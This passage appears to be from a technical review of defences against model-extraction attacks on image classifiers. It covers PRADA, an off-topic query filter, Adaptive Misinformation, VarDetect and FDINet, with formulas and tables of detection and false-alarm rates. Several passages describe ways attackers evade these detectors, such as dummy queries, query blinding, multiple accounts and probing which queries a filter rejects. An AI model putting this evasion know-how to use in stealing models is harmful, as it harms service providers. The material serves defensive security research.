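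$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

Here $d_{(1)}, \dots, d_{(n)}$ are the distances in increasing order and $\bar{d}$ is their mean. The constants $a_i$ come from the average positions of the ordered values in a normal sample. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances are spaced like a normal sample and falls when they bunch or skew. PRADA repeats the test after every query and raises an alarm when $W$ drops below a threshold $\delta$.

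### An example with ten distances

Suppose the victim classifies 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness between 0 and 1. Papernot and colleagues' attack creates a new query by raising or lowering each pixel of an old one by 0.1. If all 784 pixels change, the distance between the two queries is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$, whatever the image shows. The other distances in this table are invented, and ten distances are far fewer than PRADA requires.

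| Client | Distances | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sending digits | 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 0.98 |
| Attacker sending four digits and six altered copies | 2.8 (six times), 7, 8, 10, 11 | 0.74 |
| Attacker sending web photographs | 12, 14, 16, 16, 18, 18, 20, 20, 22, 24 | 0.98 |

The six copies form a spike at 2.8, which pulls $W$ well below a threshold of 0.9. The web photographs are twice as far apart as the customer's digits, but this doesn't affect $W$, which depends only on the shape of the distribution. Doubling every distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by four, so their ratio stays the same.

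### The comparison with Papernot's attack

Pal and colleagues set PRADA's threshold at 0.9 and tested it against both attacks. Papernot's attack started with 15 real pictures per class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with 10 per class on traffic signs.

| Victim | Real pictures in Papernot's attack | Papernot's attack flagged after | ActiveThief, 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 150 | 210 queries | Not flagged |
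| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 380 queries | Not flagged |
| Traffic signs | 430 | 710 queries | Not flagged |

When the attacker sent the real pictures first, PRADA detected the older attack after 60 to 280 altered copies, by which point the attacker had sent 2% to 5% of the planned queries.

The distances stayed roughly normally distributed throughout the ActiveThief attack when it used DFAL combined with K-center, and Pal and colleagues say the other strategies gave similar results. They attribute this to the attacker's use of only natural images. Even with DFAL, the attacker sends the victim only unaltered pictures. The strategies also choose pictures by the substitute's behaviour, not by pixel distance, so they have no obvious way of producing a spike in the distances.

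PRADA does not check whether a picture belongs to the victim's task. Juuti and colleagues used images of random pixels to simulate some of their honest customers, to show that the method does not depend on one kind of data. These images produced nearly normal distances and few false alarms, so an attacker who sent only noise would probably pass too. In their tests, PRADA did not flag an attack that begins with random images until about 5,000 queries in, when the attacker began searching for the victim's decision boundary. ActiveThief's success in evading PRADA is therefore not evidence that its queries resemble legitimate traffic, and monitors that compare queries with the victim's own data later flagged them.

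PRADA does not catch all artificial queries either. Juuti and colleagues devised an attack that changes pixels by about a quarter of the brightness range, and on traffic signs PRADA missed it at thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90. The large changes happened to produce distances like those between natural pictures. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 generated images sent to a digit classifier. The paper attributes this to distances too small to detect, but small distances alone cannot raise $W$. More likely, the generated images did not lie at a few fixed distances from one another.

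Juuti and colleagues had limited their claims to attackers with few natural images, and mentioned attacks that select from large natural collections as a separate case. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, which shares four authors with the PRADA paper, states that PRADA was not designed for Knockoff Nets. In 2020, Pal and colleagues presented their result as defeating a state-of-the-art detector. A year later, they wrote that PRADA applies only to attackers who synthesise their queries.

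### Thresholds and false alarms

The threshold of 0.9 was lenient for at least one of the three victim models. Juuti and colleagues could raise it to 0.96 for their MNIST classifier without false alarms, and a higher threshold catches more attacks. Pal and colleagues do not report the values of $W$ for ActiveThief, so we can't tell whether PRADA would have flagged the attack on MNIST at a threshold of 0.96.

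PRADA needed a lower threshold for traffic signs, 0.87, to avoid all false alarms. One group of simulated customers sent series of 30 photographs of the same sign, taken as a car approached it, as might a driving system, one of the likelier customers for a traffic-sign classifier. Distances are small within a series and large between series, so they are not normally distributed even though the customer is honest. At a threshold of 0.94, PRADA detected the attack with large alterations after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms for these series.

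At a threshold of 0.90, PRADA raised false alarms in 0.6% of the query blocks for traffic signs. Juuti and colleagues formed these blocks by dividing each client's roughly 6,000 queries into groups of 50. With 20 simulated clients, 0.6% is about 14 blocks. These could all belong to one client or to 14 different ones, so between 5% and 70% of honest customers would have triggered an alarm. The low end is more plausible, because each test reuses most of the client's earlier distances and alarms should therefore cluster. A provider that blocks accounts after one alarm needs the rate per customer, which the paper does not give.

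### Later tests with natural photographs

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021), a later comparison, chose the thresholds more carefully. It simulated 10,000 honest users and 10,000 attackers for each attack, and set PRADA's threshold to flag at most 0.05% of the honest users. Two of the attacks alter real pictures, as Papernot's does. The other two are versions of Knockoff Nets that send natural photographs, either from the other CIFAR dataset or from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet pictures. The table shows the share of attackers that PRADA caught.

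| Victim | Queries seen | Altered pictures (two attacks) | Other CIFAR dataset | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 96.7%, 94.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 67.3%, 73.5% | 0% | 0% |

For CIFAR-10 with 500 queries, PRADA missed over 95% of the attackers who sent natural photographs, even though its threshold was 0.973, much stricter than the 0.9 in the ActiveThief test. This supports Pal and colleagues' conclusion, although these attackers did not use active learning and the monitor received at most 1,000 of their queries.

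PRADA's scores partly separated attackers from honest users in the CIFAR-10 attacks. If one attacker using CIFAR-100 photographs and one honest user are picked at random, the attacker has the more suspicious score 86% of the time, so a provider willing to accept more false alarms could have caught more of these attackers. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 queries, the attacker has the more suspicious score only 13% of the time, so raising the threshold there would mostly flag honest users.

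In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap when they queried a digit classifier with pictures of clothing and a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 photographs. The attackers' distances fit a normal distribution slightly less well than those of honest users, but the difference was too small to tell the two groups apart reliably. Mixing CIFAR-10 pictures with the CIFAR-100 photographs made little difference, even when the CIFAR-10 pictures made up 30% of the queries. An abrupt change of subject in a client's queries therefore may not show clearly in the distances.

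### Evading the test on purpose

An attacker who alters pictures can also evade PRADA, but only by sending many extra queries. Juuti and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the algorithm and its threshold, and who sends dummy queries to fill the gaps in the distribution of distances. For Papernot's attack on MNIST, the attacker would need at least 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 useful queries. Across the attacks they tested, the dummies outnumbered the useful queries by three to ten times. These are minimum figures, because Juuti and colleagues calculated the distances the attacker would need but didn't produce pictures that had them. When they tried to make such pictures by adding noise, they either created a second spike in the distribution or had to discard thousands of candidates for each usable one.

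*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) adds that an attacker could exploit pixel distance through query blinding, transforming each picture before sending it so that related queries no longer look alike. Spreading the queries over several accounts is even simpler. PRADA tests each client separately, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts would defeat it. *FlowGuard* (2026), which concerns models that detect intrusions into energy systems, reports that PRADA failed when attackers coordinated their accounts in this way.

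Zhao and colleagues say detectors of this type are good at recognising large numbers of structured queries but vulnerable to attackers who imitate benign patterns. ActiveThief evaded PRADA without trying to imitate benign patterns, using one account and no dummy queries.

### PRADA on text

Pal and colleagues tested PRADA only on their image classifiers because Juuti and colleagues had defined a distance for images but not for text. Researchers have since adapted PRADA to text, and *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes it among three query detectors in a benchmark for large language models.

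Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, converted each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and applied PRADA to the embeddings. They tested 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, in batches of 1,500 queries. PRADA flagged 77.8% of the batches with only attack queries, 7.3% of those with only normal queries, and 18.9% of those with 5% attack queries. A test that compared each batch with past normal queries did better on all three measures.

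In the *HODA* tests, PRADA caught a larger share of the text attacks than of the natural-photograph attacks, but with far more false alarms. The 77.8% is also an average over very different attacks. Some used fixed templates or medical questions, while others used Wikipedia-based text like that in the BERT experiments, which is closer to ActiveThief's text queries.

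## A filter for off-topic queries

PRADA never checks whether a picture belongs to the victim's task, so it missed ActiveThief. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues built a detector that makes this check. They also reproduced Knockoff Nets, with copies that reached 75% to 97% of the victim's accuracy, and looked for conditions that weaken the attack.

### What weakened the copies

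The lowest share, 75%, was for the diabetic eye disease classifier, for which Orekondy and colleagues had reported 82%. Atli and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the two victims' outputs for the queries. Their copy was more accurate than Orekondy and colleagues' copy, but the share was lower because their victim was better by a larger margin.

Label-only answers hurt the copies most when the victim had many classes. The paper's own comparison of labels with probabilities uses copies that were mostly weaker than those in the main reproduction, so it exaggerates some of the losses. Slides from a talk on *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* give label-only results that are comparable with the main copies:

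| Victim's task | Classes | Copy from probabilities | Copy from labels | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech objects | 256 | 72.2% | 57.2% | 15.0 |
| Bird species | 200 | 70.9% | 42.5% | 28.4 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 94.8% | 91.9% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.2% | 84.4% | 3.8 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 53.5% | 53.5% | 0 |

The small loss on CIFAR-10 fits the team's description of it better than the 17.5 points in the paper's table.

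A different architecture mattered less. When the attacker built the copy on VGG16 instead of the victim's ResNet-34, accuracy fell by 4.7 points on traffic signs and 5.3 on CIFAR-10. Against the small victims trained from scratch, VGG16 copies did slightly better than ResNet-34 copies, by 1.7 points on signs and 3.3 on CIFAR-10. (The slides give the ResNet-34 copy a higher score on CIFAR-10, which would reverse the order there.)

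The least varied queries, which consisted only of retina photographs, did the most damage.

### A classifier in front of the model

The filter is a second classifier that labels each query as on-topic or off-topic before it reaches the victim model. To train it, Atli and colleagues used the victim's training pictures as on-topic examples and 90,000 ImageNet photographs as off-topic ones. For a victim that classifies traffic signs, the filter learns to separate signs from the other kinds of things people photograph and post on the web.

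The team compared several designs on the bird classifier. A 34-layer network trained from scratch detected 94% of the attack queries but also flagged 20% of the honest ones. The best design used a 101-layer network already trained on ImageNet. The team froze its weights and replaced its last layer with logistic regression. If $h(x)$ is the list of features that the frozen network computes for picture $x$, the filter's output is

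$$P(\text{off-topic} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. This version detected 93% of attack queries and flagged 7% of honest ones, and a 152-layer network did no better. Because the features never change, a provider can compute them once and then train the filter in minutes on an ordinary processor.

The filter keeps no record of earlier queries. An attacker can defeat PRADA by spreading queries over many accounts, but this does not help against this filter, because a photograph of a kitchen is off-topic whichever account sends it.

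### Detection and false alarms by task

Atli and colleagues tested the filter on 10,000 ImageNet photographs held out of its training data and 20,000 photographs from OpenImages, another large public collection. For honest queries, they used the victim's test pictures.

| Victim's task | ImageNet queries detected | OpenImages queries detected | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 99% | 99% | 1% |
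| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% | 7% |
| Caltech objects | 63% | 61% | 41–44% |

The paper's headline claim that the defence detects up to 99% of attack queries holds for two of the five tasks. For Caltech, the filter is useless because a provider cannot reject four in ten legitimate queries. Caltech's 256 categories cover much the same everyday objects as ImageNet, so many ImageNet images are on-topic for a Caltech classifier. The team concludes that the filter suits services with a specific task, such as recognising traffic signs, better than general-purpose classifiers.

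The Caltech figures are also less certain than the others. The false-alarm rate should not depend on the attacker's photographs, yet it is 44% in one test and 41% in the other. The slides swap the column headings, which would change 63% detection with 44% false alarms to 56% detection with 37% false alarms, though the filter would be unfit for use either way.

The team compared the filter with three general detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. The simplest, called the baseline, flags a picture when the victim's top probability is low. ODIN also uses the victim's probabilities. The third uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a picture's features lie from the nearest class, relative to the spread of the training pictures. The table gives the share of ImageNet queries that each general detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the share that the filter caught at its own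 false-alarm rate.

| Victim's task | Filter (false alarms) | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 99% (1%) | 5% | 49% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% (1%) | 77% | 94% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% (4%) | 33% | 60% | 91% |
| Bird species | 93% (7%) | 39% | 43% | 12% |
| Caltech objects | 63% (44%) | 13% | 11% | 5% |

The filter has its largest lead on birds, where the best general detector caught only 54% of attack queries at the same 7% false-alarm rate. On Caltech, the general detectors did better than the filter. At a false-alarm rate of 44%, the baseline caught 87% of attack queries and ODIN caught 88%. A victim's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether a query is on-topic. For retina photographs, the baseline caught 5% of attack queries, so the victim was about as confident about ordinary web photographs as about real retinas.

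### Training on the attacker's kind of data

Pal and colleagues object that the filter assumes access to the attacker's dataset, which they call unrealistic. Taken literally, the objection is too strong, because the filter was not trained on the photographs it had to detect. But its training photographs and the attacker's both came from ImageNet, and the frozen network was trained on ImageNet too, whereas a provider does not know which collection an attacker will use.

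The OpenImages test addresses part of the objection. The filter was trained without OpenImages photographs, and its detection rate was the same on four tasks and two points lower on Caltech. A provider evidently doesn't need to guess the exact collection an attacker will use. But OpenImages is the collection most similar to ImageNet that the team could have chosen, since both are broad sets of everyday web photographs. The test didn't cover drawings, X-rays or random pixels, or an attacker who queries a bird classifier with pictures of butterflies.

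The Mahalanobis detector is not trained to recognise ImageNet as a separate class, yet it did as well as the filter on retina photographs and came within five points of it on CIFAR-10. For these victims, a provider could detect most web photographs without training a classifier on similar ones. On birds, the filter's advantage may depend on having been trained on the attacker's kind of data.

The filter may have scored high on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs by detecting blur. The pictures in both datasets were 32 by 32 pixels, and the team enlarged them to 224 by 224, which makes them blurry. ImageNet photographs start out much larger, so a classifier could separate the two groups fairly well by sharpness alone. The attacker could then pass the filter by shrinking each photograph and enlarging it again. The paper contains no such test. The retina and bird pictures did not have this problem, so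 blur cannot explain the filter's success on those two tasks.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate costs

Suppose a traffic-sign service receives a million queries a day, and one attacker sends 1,000 of them to stay within a free allowance. A filter that detects 95% of attack queries and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would flag about 950 attack queries and 49,950 honest ones each day.

| | Queries | Flagged |
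|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Attacker | 1,000 | 950 |

The service would reject almost 50,000 honest queries a day, and 98% of all flagged queries would be honest. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the traffic is hostile, the filter detects a share $t$ of it and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of flagged queries that are hostile is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

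With the filter's reported rates for traffic signs, $t = 0.99$ and $f = 0.01$, the service would still reject 9,990 honest queries to stop 990 hostile ones. If the attacker sent ActiveThief's largest budget of 30,000 queries in one day, 63% of the queries flagged at the 5% rate would be honest.

The provider also can't close an account after one flagged query. If the filter had a 5% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were independent, a customer who sent 200 pictures would have ten flagged on average, and only about one such customer in 28,000 would have none. Real mistakes would probably cluster, for instance on customers with old cameras or dirty lenses, so some customers would be spared false alarms while others would find the service unusable.

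Pal and colleagues note that an alarm for every suspicious query could overwhelm the provider's security team, and that honest customers sometimes send outliers too. They add that a single outlier is no threat, because extraction takes thousands of queries.

The provider can avoid most of these problems by withholding answers to flagged queries instead of raising alarms. If 95% of the photographs get no answer, the attacker has to send about 600,000 to collect 30,000 answers. At a 99% detection rate, the number rises to 3 million, more than twice the size of ImageNet's usual pool. But many of the photographs that pass would be those that most resemble the victim's own data, which may make them more useful to the attacker than the average query.

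### Attackers with pictures of the right kind

An attacker who sends their own photographs of road signs looks like a customer. Atli and colleagues write that a filter would then do no better than chance, and that the same limit applies to every method that looks for out-of-distribution queries. They argue this from the design and did not measure it, though the Caltech result comes close to demonstrating it. They conclude that an attacker with enough unlabelled data of this kind would be "virtually undetectable".

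Other measures also have drawbacks. A provider could demand payment in advance for more than 100,000 queries, which would make it expensive to spread an attack over many accounts but would also shut out small customers. Identity checks and rate limits inconvenience everyone and only slow the attacker down. The team therefore recommends more work on deterrents such as watermarking. In one such scheme, DAWN, the provider occasionally returns a false answer. A copy trained on these answers reproduces them, so the provider can later show where the copy came from. This works only if the attacker lets the public query the copy.

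Off-topic queries are thus easier to catch, provided that the defender checks the topic. ActiveThief's attacker has only off-topic queries to send, but might still get some past a filter, since a large web collection contains some street scenes. An attacker who notices which queries go unanswered could also train a model to predict which ones the filter will reject, and avoid sending them. Atli and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may try to evade detectors based on machine learning, and they left this problem for later work. Their simulated attackers chose photographs at random, so it is also unknown whether the filter would flag pictures chosen by K-center or DFAL more or less often.

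### Wrong answers to off-topic queries

If the service refuses a query, the attacker learns that the query failed. The provider can instead return a false answer. In a test reported in the slides, the service answered flagged queries with the victim model's real probabilities in shuffled order, so the probabilities no longer matched their classes.

| Victim's task | Copy, no defence | Copy, shuffled answers |
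|---|---|---|
| Caltech objects | 72.2% | 29.5% |
| Bird species | 70.9% | 20.1% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 53.5% | 28.0% |
| Traffic signs | 94.8% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 2.8% |

The CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy was far below the 10% expected from guessing. It must have learned to avoid the correct class, so the shuffled answers still carried some information about the real ones. If the service used the same shuffle every time, an attacker with a few labelled pictures could undo it.

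Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, proposed a more careful version. It needs no separate filter, because it uses the victim's top probability $p_{(1)}$ to decide whether a query is off-topic. A second network, the misinformation model $\hat{f}$, supplies the false answers. The customer receives a mixture of the two models' probabilities:

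$$y' = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\nu\,(p_{(1)} - \tau)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold, and $\nu$, which Kariyappa and Qureshi set to 1,000, controls how abruptly the answer changes. With a threshold of 0.9, a top probability of 0.95 makes $\alpha$ practically zero, and the customer gets the victim's answer. At 0.6, $\alpha$ is practically 1, and the customer gets a false answer. The two answers are noticeably mixed only when the top probability is within a few thousandths of the threshold. At 0.901, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.27. Raising the threshold therefore sends more queries to the misinformation model, although the paper's text mistakenly states the opposite.

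The misinformation model is trained on the victim's training data to give wrong answers. For a picture $x$ with correct class $y$, its loss is $-\ln(1 - \hat{f}_y(x))$. The loss is 2.30 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when that probability is 0.01.

The baseline's results show that the top probability alone is a poor detector. Kariyappa and Qureshi improve it with outlier exposure, in which they also train the victim to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when given unrelated pictures. The provider therefore needs some off-topic data, so the objection to the filter applies here too. But in these tests the training outliers and the attacker's queries came from different datasets. For example, the flower classifier was trained with indoor scenes as outliers, while the attacker queried it with ImageNet photographs.

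### The cost to honest users

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence against a Knockoff Nets attack with 50,000 queries, on classifiers of digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 pictures and 17 kinds of flower. They report that it lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

The defence reduced accuracy for honest users more in the paper's most striking example, the flower classifier. The copy reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that distorts every answer. Both figures apply when the defended classifier is 91.1% accurate, but the paper lists the flower model at 98.2%. At this setting, honest users therefore lost about seven points of accuracy and saw almost five times as many errors, so the 0.5% and the 14.3% are separate results.

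Adaptive Misinformation still does better than Prediction Poisoning. As Prediction Poisoning distorts its answers more, its accuracy for honest users drops towards zero, while copies of the digit and flower classifiers stay near 50% accuracy. Kariyappa and Qureshi explain that the copies still learn because the distorted answers stay correlated with the real ones. Their own defence leaves confident answers unchanged and replaces the others entirely.

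Even if the average harm is small, a few customers may be badly affected. The test pictures came from the same distribution as the training data, so the victim may have low confidence on real customers' pictures more often than the tests suggest. An honest customer with an unclear picture would get a false answer, as with the hybrid victim that Shafran and colleagues later built. In discussing watermarks, Atli and colleagues warn that deliberate false answers may be unacceptable in uses such as malware detection. A filter that refuses to answer at least lets the customer try again.

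*Isolation and Induction* (2023) lists Adaptive Misinformation among defences that, as a group, require heavy computation and have unfavourable trade-offs. The criticism about computation seems harsh for Adaptive Misinformation, because the service runs one extra network and less than doubles its computation. Prediction Poisoning needs several orders of magnitude more.

An attacker who knows about the defence could keep only the confident answers, assuming that the real victim produced them. The certainty reward in Knockoff Nets already favours such queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that few off-topic pictures get a real answer, so the attacker would need a much larger budget, and that the provider could make the two models' confidence look alike. They did not test either reply. They also suggest blocking users who send a large share of off-topic queries, but this would require keeping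 a record of each user's queries, a requirement they criticise in other defences.

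## VarDetect and the monitoring of users over time

One flagged picture is weak evidence against a customer, but a long run of off-topic pictures from the same account is much stronger. In the 2021 paper that reran the ActiveThief strategies, Pal and colleagues built a monitor called VarDetect to look for such runs. Like PRADA, it records each account's queries. PRADA compares those queries with one another, whereas VarDetect compares them with the victim's training data, so it can detect when a customer of a traffic-sign service keeps sending pictures of kitchens.

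### Encoding the queries

Comparing pictures pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge whether they show similar things, so VarDetect first converts each picture into 32 numbers using a variational autoencoder. This consists of an encoder, which compresses the picture into the numbers, and a decoder, which is trained alongside it to rebuild the picture from them. For each number, the encoder outputs an average and a spread, and the decoder receives a value drawn at random from the distribution they define. Training also pulls the encodings towards a distribution chosen in advance, usually a bell curve centred on zero.

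VarDetect maps the victim's training pictures to a cloud centered on 0 in all 32 dimensions, and outliers to a cloud centered on 5 in all 32. The centers are $5\sqrt{32}$, or about 28, units apart, while each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

The provider needs examples of outliers to train the encoder. Pal and colleagues objected to the filter trained on ImageNet because it assumes that the provider has the attacker's pictures, so they made outliers by blending each training picture with random noise. An encoder trained on noisy traffic signs is not guaranteed to place a picture of a kitchen among the outliers. In their plots for the clothing classifier, however, the encodings of all three kinds of attack query they tried lay away from the training data and towards the outliers.

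*SAME* (2023), a paper on another detector, warns that training on stand-in outliers works poorly when they differ greatly from the real attack queries. By that reasoning, VarDetect should detect random pixels easily and natural photographs with difficulty, as it did on two of the three victim models.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

VarDetect keeps an account's last 100 queries. Once the record is full, each new query replaces the oldest, and the monitor measures how far the 100 encodings are from those of the training data. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two sets of encodings $A$ and $B$, it is

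$$\text{MMD}(A, B) = \left\lVert \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\phi(a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\phi(b) \right\rVert_2$$

The function $\phi$ expands each encoding into a much longer list of features. Comparing only the averages of the encodings would miss a user whose queries lie half on one side of the training data and half on the other. The averages of $\phi$ also reflect how the encodings are spread.

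The monitor never has to compute $\phi$, because the result depends only on how similar the encodings are in pairs. The similarity of two encodings $z$ and $z'$ is

$$K(z, z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical encodings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. VarDetect adds up five versions of $K$, with widths $\sigma$ from 1 to 20. The squared MMD is the average similarity within $A$, plus the average similarity within $B$, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets.

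Suppose each encoding is a single number, the training data has encodings 0 and 1, and the only width is $\sigma = 5$. The average similarity within the training data, including each encoding's similarity to itself, is 0.990.

| User | Encodings | Similarity within the user's queries | Similarity to the training data | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 and 2 | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.10 |
| Attacker | 5 and 6 | 0.990 | 0.606 | 0.88 |

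The attacker's queries are as similar to one another as the training pictures are, but they do not resemble those pictures. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two users.

To save computation, VarDetect averages the MMD over 100 random draws of 20 encodings from each side. Two random samples rarely match exactly, so even an honest user scores slightly above zero. (The survey by Zhao and colleagues mistakenly attributes an MMD test to PRADA.)

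### Which users set off the alarm

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect with classifiers of clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. For each task, they trained both the victim and the encoder on only half of the classes. One simulated honest user sent test pictures from those classes. Another sent pictures from the omitted classes, as a customer might send a kind of sign that the classifier wasn't trained on.

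Of the three attackers, the first sent random pixels, the second sent altered copies of real pictures, as in Papernot's attack, and the third sent ImageNet photographs chosen by ActiveThief's combination of DFAL and K-center. The table shows the highest of the six thresholds tested (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5) at which each user still set off the alarm.

| User | Clothing | Traffic signs | House numbers |
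|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, known classes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, unseen classes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Attacker, ImageNet photographs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacker, altered real pictures | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Attacker, random pixels | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Of the thresholds tested, only 0.5 led VarDetect to flag all three attackers and neither honest user on every task. At 1.0, it missed the ActiveThief attack on traffic signs and house numbers. At 0.25, it flagged honest users with unseen classes on clothing and traffic signs. Because the workable range is narrow, a provider that sets the threshold using only honest traffic could easily set it too high or too low.

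Pal and colleagues report only whether each kind of user set off the alarm. They do not give a false-alarm rate over many simulated customers, as the HODA comparison did for PRADA. That rate matters because VarDetect repeats its test after every query, so a busy customer has thousands of chances to cross the threshold by accident.

### What blocking does to the copy

In a second test, with all the classes restored to the training data, VarDetect blocked each account as soon as the account crossed the threshold. The table compares copies made with 100,000 queries without monitoring to copies made from the answers attackers received before VarDetect blocked them.

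| Victim | ImageNet photographs, no monitor | ImageNet photographs, blocked | Altered real pictures, no monitor | Altered real pictures, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 80.77% | 12.24% | 84.66% | 75.50% |
| Traffic signs | 84.45% | 6.74% | 90.44% | 54.07% |
| House numbers | 82.49% | 15.67% | 71.12% | 41.38% |

The main text reports that accuracy on traffic signs fell from 93.96% to 6.74%, but the higher figure is one of the misplaced transferability scores, so the table above uses figures from the appendix. The drop is still very large, and the blocked copies made from ImageNet photographs were little more accurate than guessing.

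The threshold that produced these results is also unclear, because the text gives 0.25 twice but the appendix table captions give 0.5. If 0.25 is correct, the monitor that stopped the attackers would also have blocked honest customers who sent unseen kinds of clothing or traffic signs. The blocking test did not include such customers.

Active learning did not help the attackers once VarDetect could block them. On traffic signs, the five ActiveThief strategies, including random choice, produced copies that were between 5.8% and 7.6% accurate. None of the strategies collected enough answers to make a useful copy, whichever pictures they chose.

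The attacker who used altered real pictures did much better. On clothing, blocking lowered this attacker's accuracy by only nine points, so the paper's statement that the attacks were "foiled" is too strong. This attacker starts with real pictures of the right kind, and even a few answers about those can be useful. As with the filter, the protection is weakest against someone who already has on-topic data.

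Blocking reduced transferability less than accuracy. For copies made from ImageNet photographs, transferability fell from 81% to 56% on clothing, from 94% to 38% on traffic signs and from 93% to 27% on house numbers. The clothing copy's accuracy was close to chance, yet 56% of its adversarial examples fooled the victim. Much of this is probably due to the size of the perturbations, since large ones can fool a classifier even when the copy used to make them is poor.

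Attackers who knew about the monitor faced higher costs, but VarDetect did not always catch them.

### Honest customers with unusual pictures

VarDetect assumes that honest customers send pictures relevant to the classifier's task. Its simulated customers sent pictures from the same collections as the training data, which is the easiest case. A company that sends every frame from a dashboard camera to a traffic-sign classifier would send many pictures without a sign, and its last 100 queries could look like an attack. Pal and colleagues suggest that the provider's security team check each alarm and add the customer's pictures to the encoder's training data if the alarm is false. This could work for a few large customers, but checking alarms for thousands of small ones would take a lot of staff time.

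A later detector shows how much the results depend on who counts as honest. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, use the victim's own internal features instead of a separate encoder. For each class, they choose 20 or 100 training pictures that the victim classifies with high confidence, which they call anchors. If the victim labels a query $x$ as class $c$, FDINet measures the distance between the query's features and those of each anchor for that class:

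$$I_j^l = \lVert F^l(x) - F^l(x_{c,j}) \rVert_2$$

Here $F^l$ gives the victim's features at layer $l$, and $x_{c,j}$ is the $j$th anchor for class $c$. The victim may label a tomato "no entry", but the tomato's features are likely to differ from those of real no-entry signs at some layer.

With 20 anchors and five layers, each query gives 100 distances. A small classifier, trained on the victim's training pictures and an auxiliary set of outside pictures, uses these distances to label the query honest or hostile. FDINet flags a batch of queries if the share labeled hostile is above a threshold. The table gives the share of ActiveThief batches that each detector flagged. SEAT is an earlier detector that looks for unusually similar queries.

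| Victim's task | FDINet, 50 queries | FDINet, 500 queries | PRADA, 500 queries | SEAT, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 92% | 39% | 45% |
| Traffic signs | 96% | 95% | 1% | 55% |
| Faces | 97% | 93% | 1% | 0% |
| Skin cancer | 90% | 80% | 26% | 63% |

FDINet flagged at most 2.9% of honest batches of 50 and none of the batches of 500. PRADA's 39% on CIFAR-10 means little, because it also flagged 36% of the honest batches. Yao and colleagues say VarDetect handles natural, altered and synthetic queries, but they left it out of the comparison.

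These "ActiveThief" attackers sent the traffic-sign classifier signs from another collection and the skin-cancer classifier other pictures of skin, rather than off-topic photographs. Detecting such queries is harder than detecting off-topic ones, and Atli and colleagues had expected it to be nearly impossible. But an honest customer might also send signs from another collection. VarDetect's tests treated pictures of related, unseen classes as honest traffic, while FDINet's tests treated related pictures from outside the victim's dataset as an attack. The low false-alarm rates apply only to customers whose pictures come from the victim's own dataset.

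The auxiliary pictures also gave FDINet an advantage. For three of the four victims, they came from a separate part of the same collection as the attacker's queries, so the detector may have learned to recognise the collection. For the fourth, the face classifier, the two sets came from different collections, and FDINet still detected 97% of the batches of 50.

*FlowGuard* later reported less favourable results for FDINet, which flagged 53% of honest CIFAR-10 queries and did no better than chance against one of two attacks with generated pictures. However, FDINet scored queries one at a time in that test, although it was designed to score them in batches.

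### One attacker with many accounts

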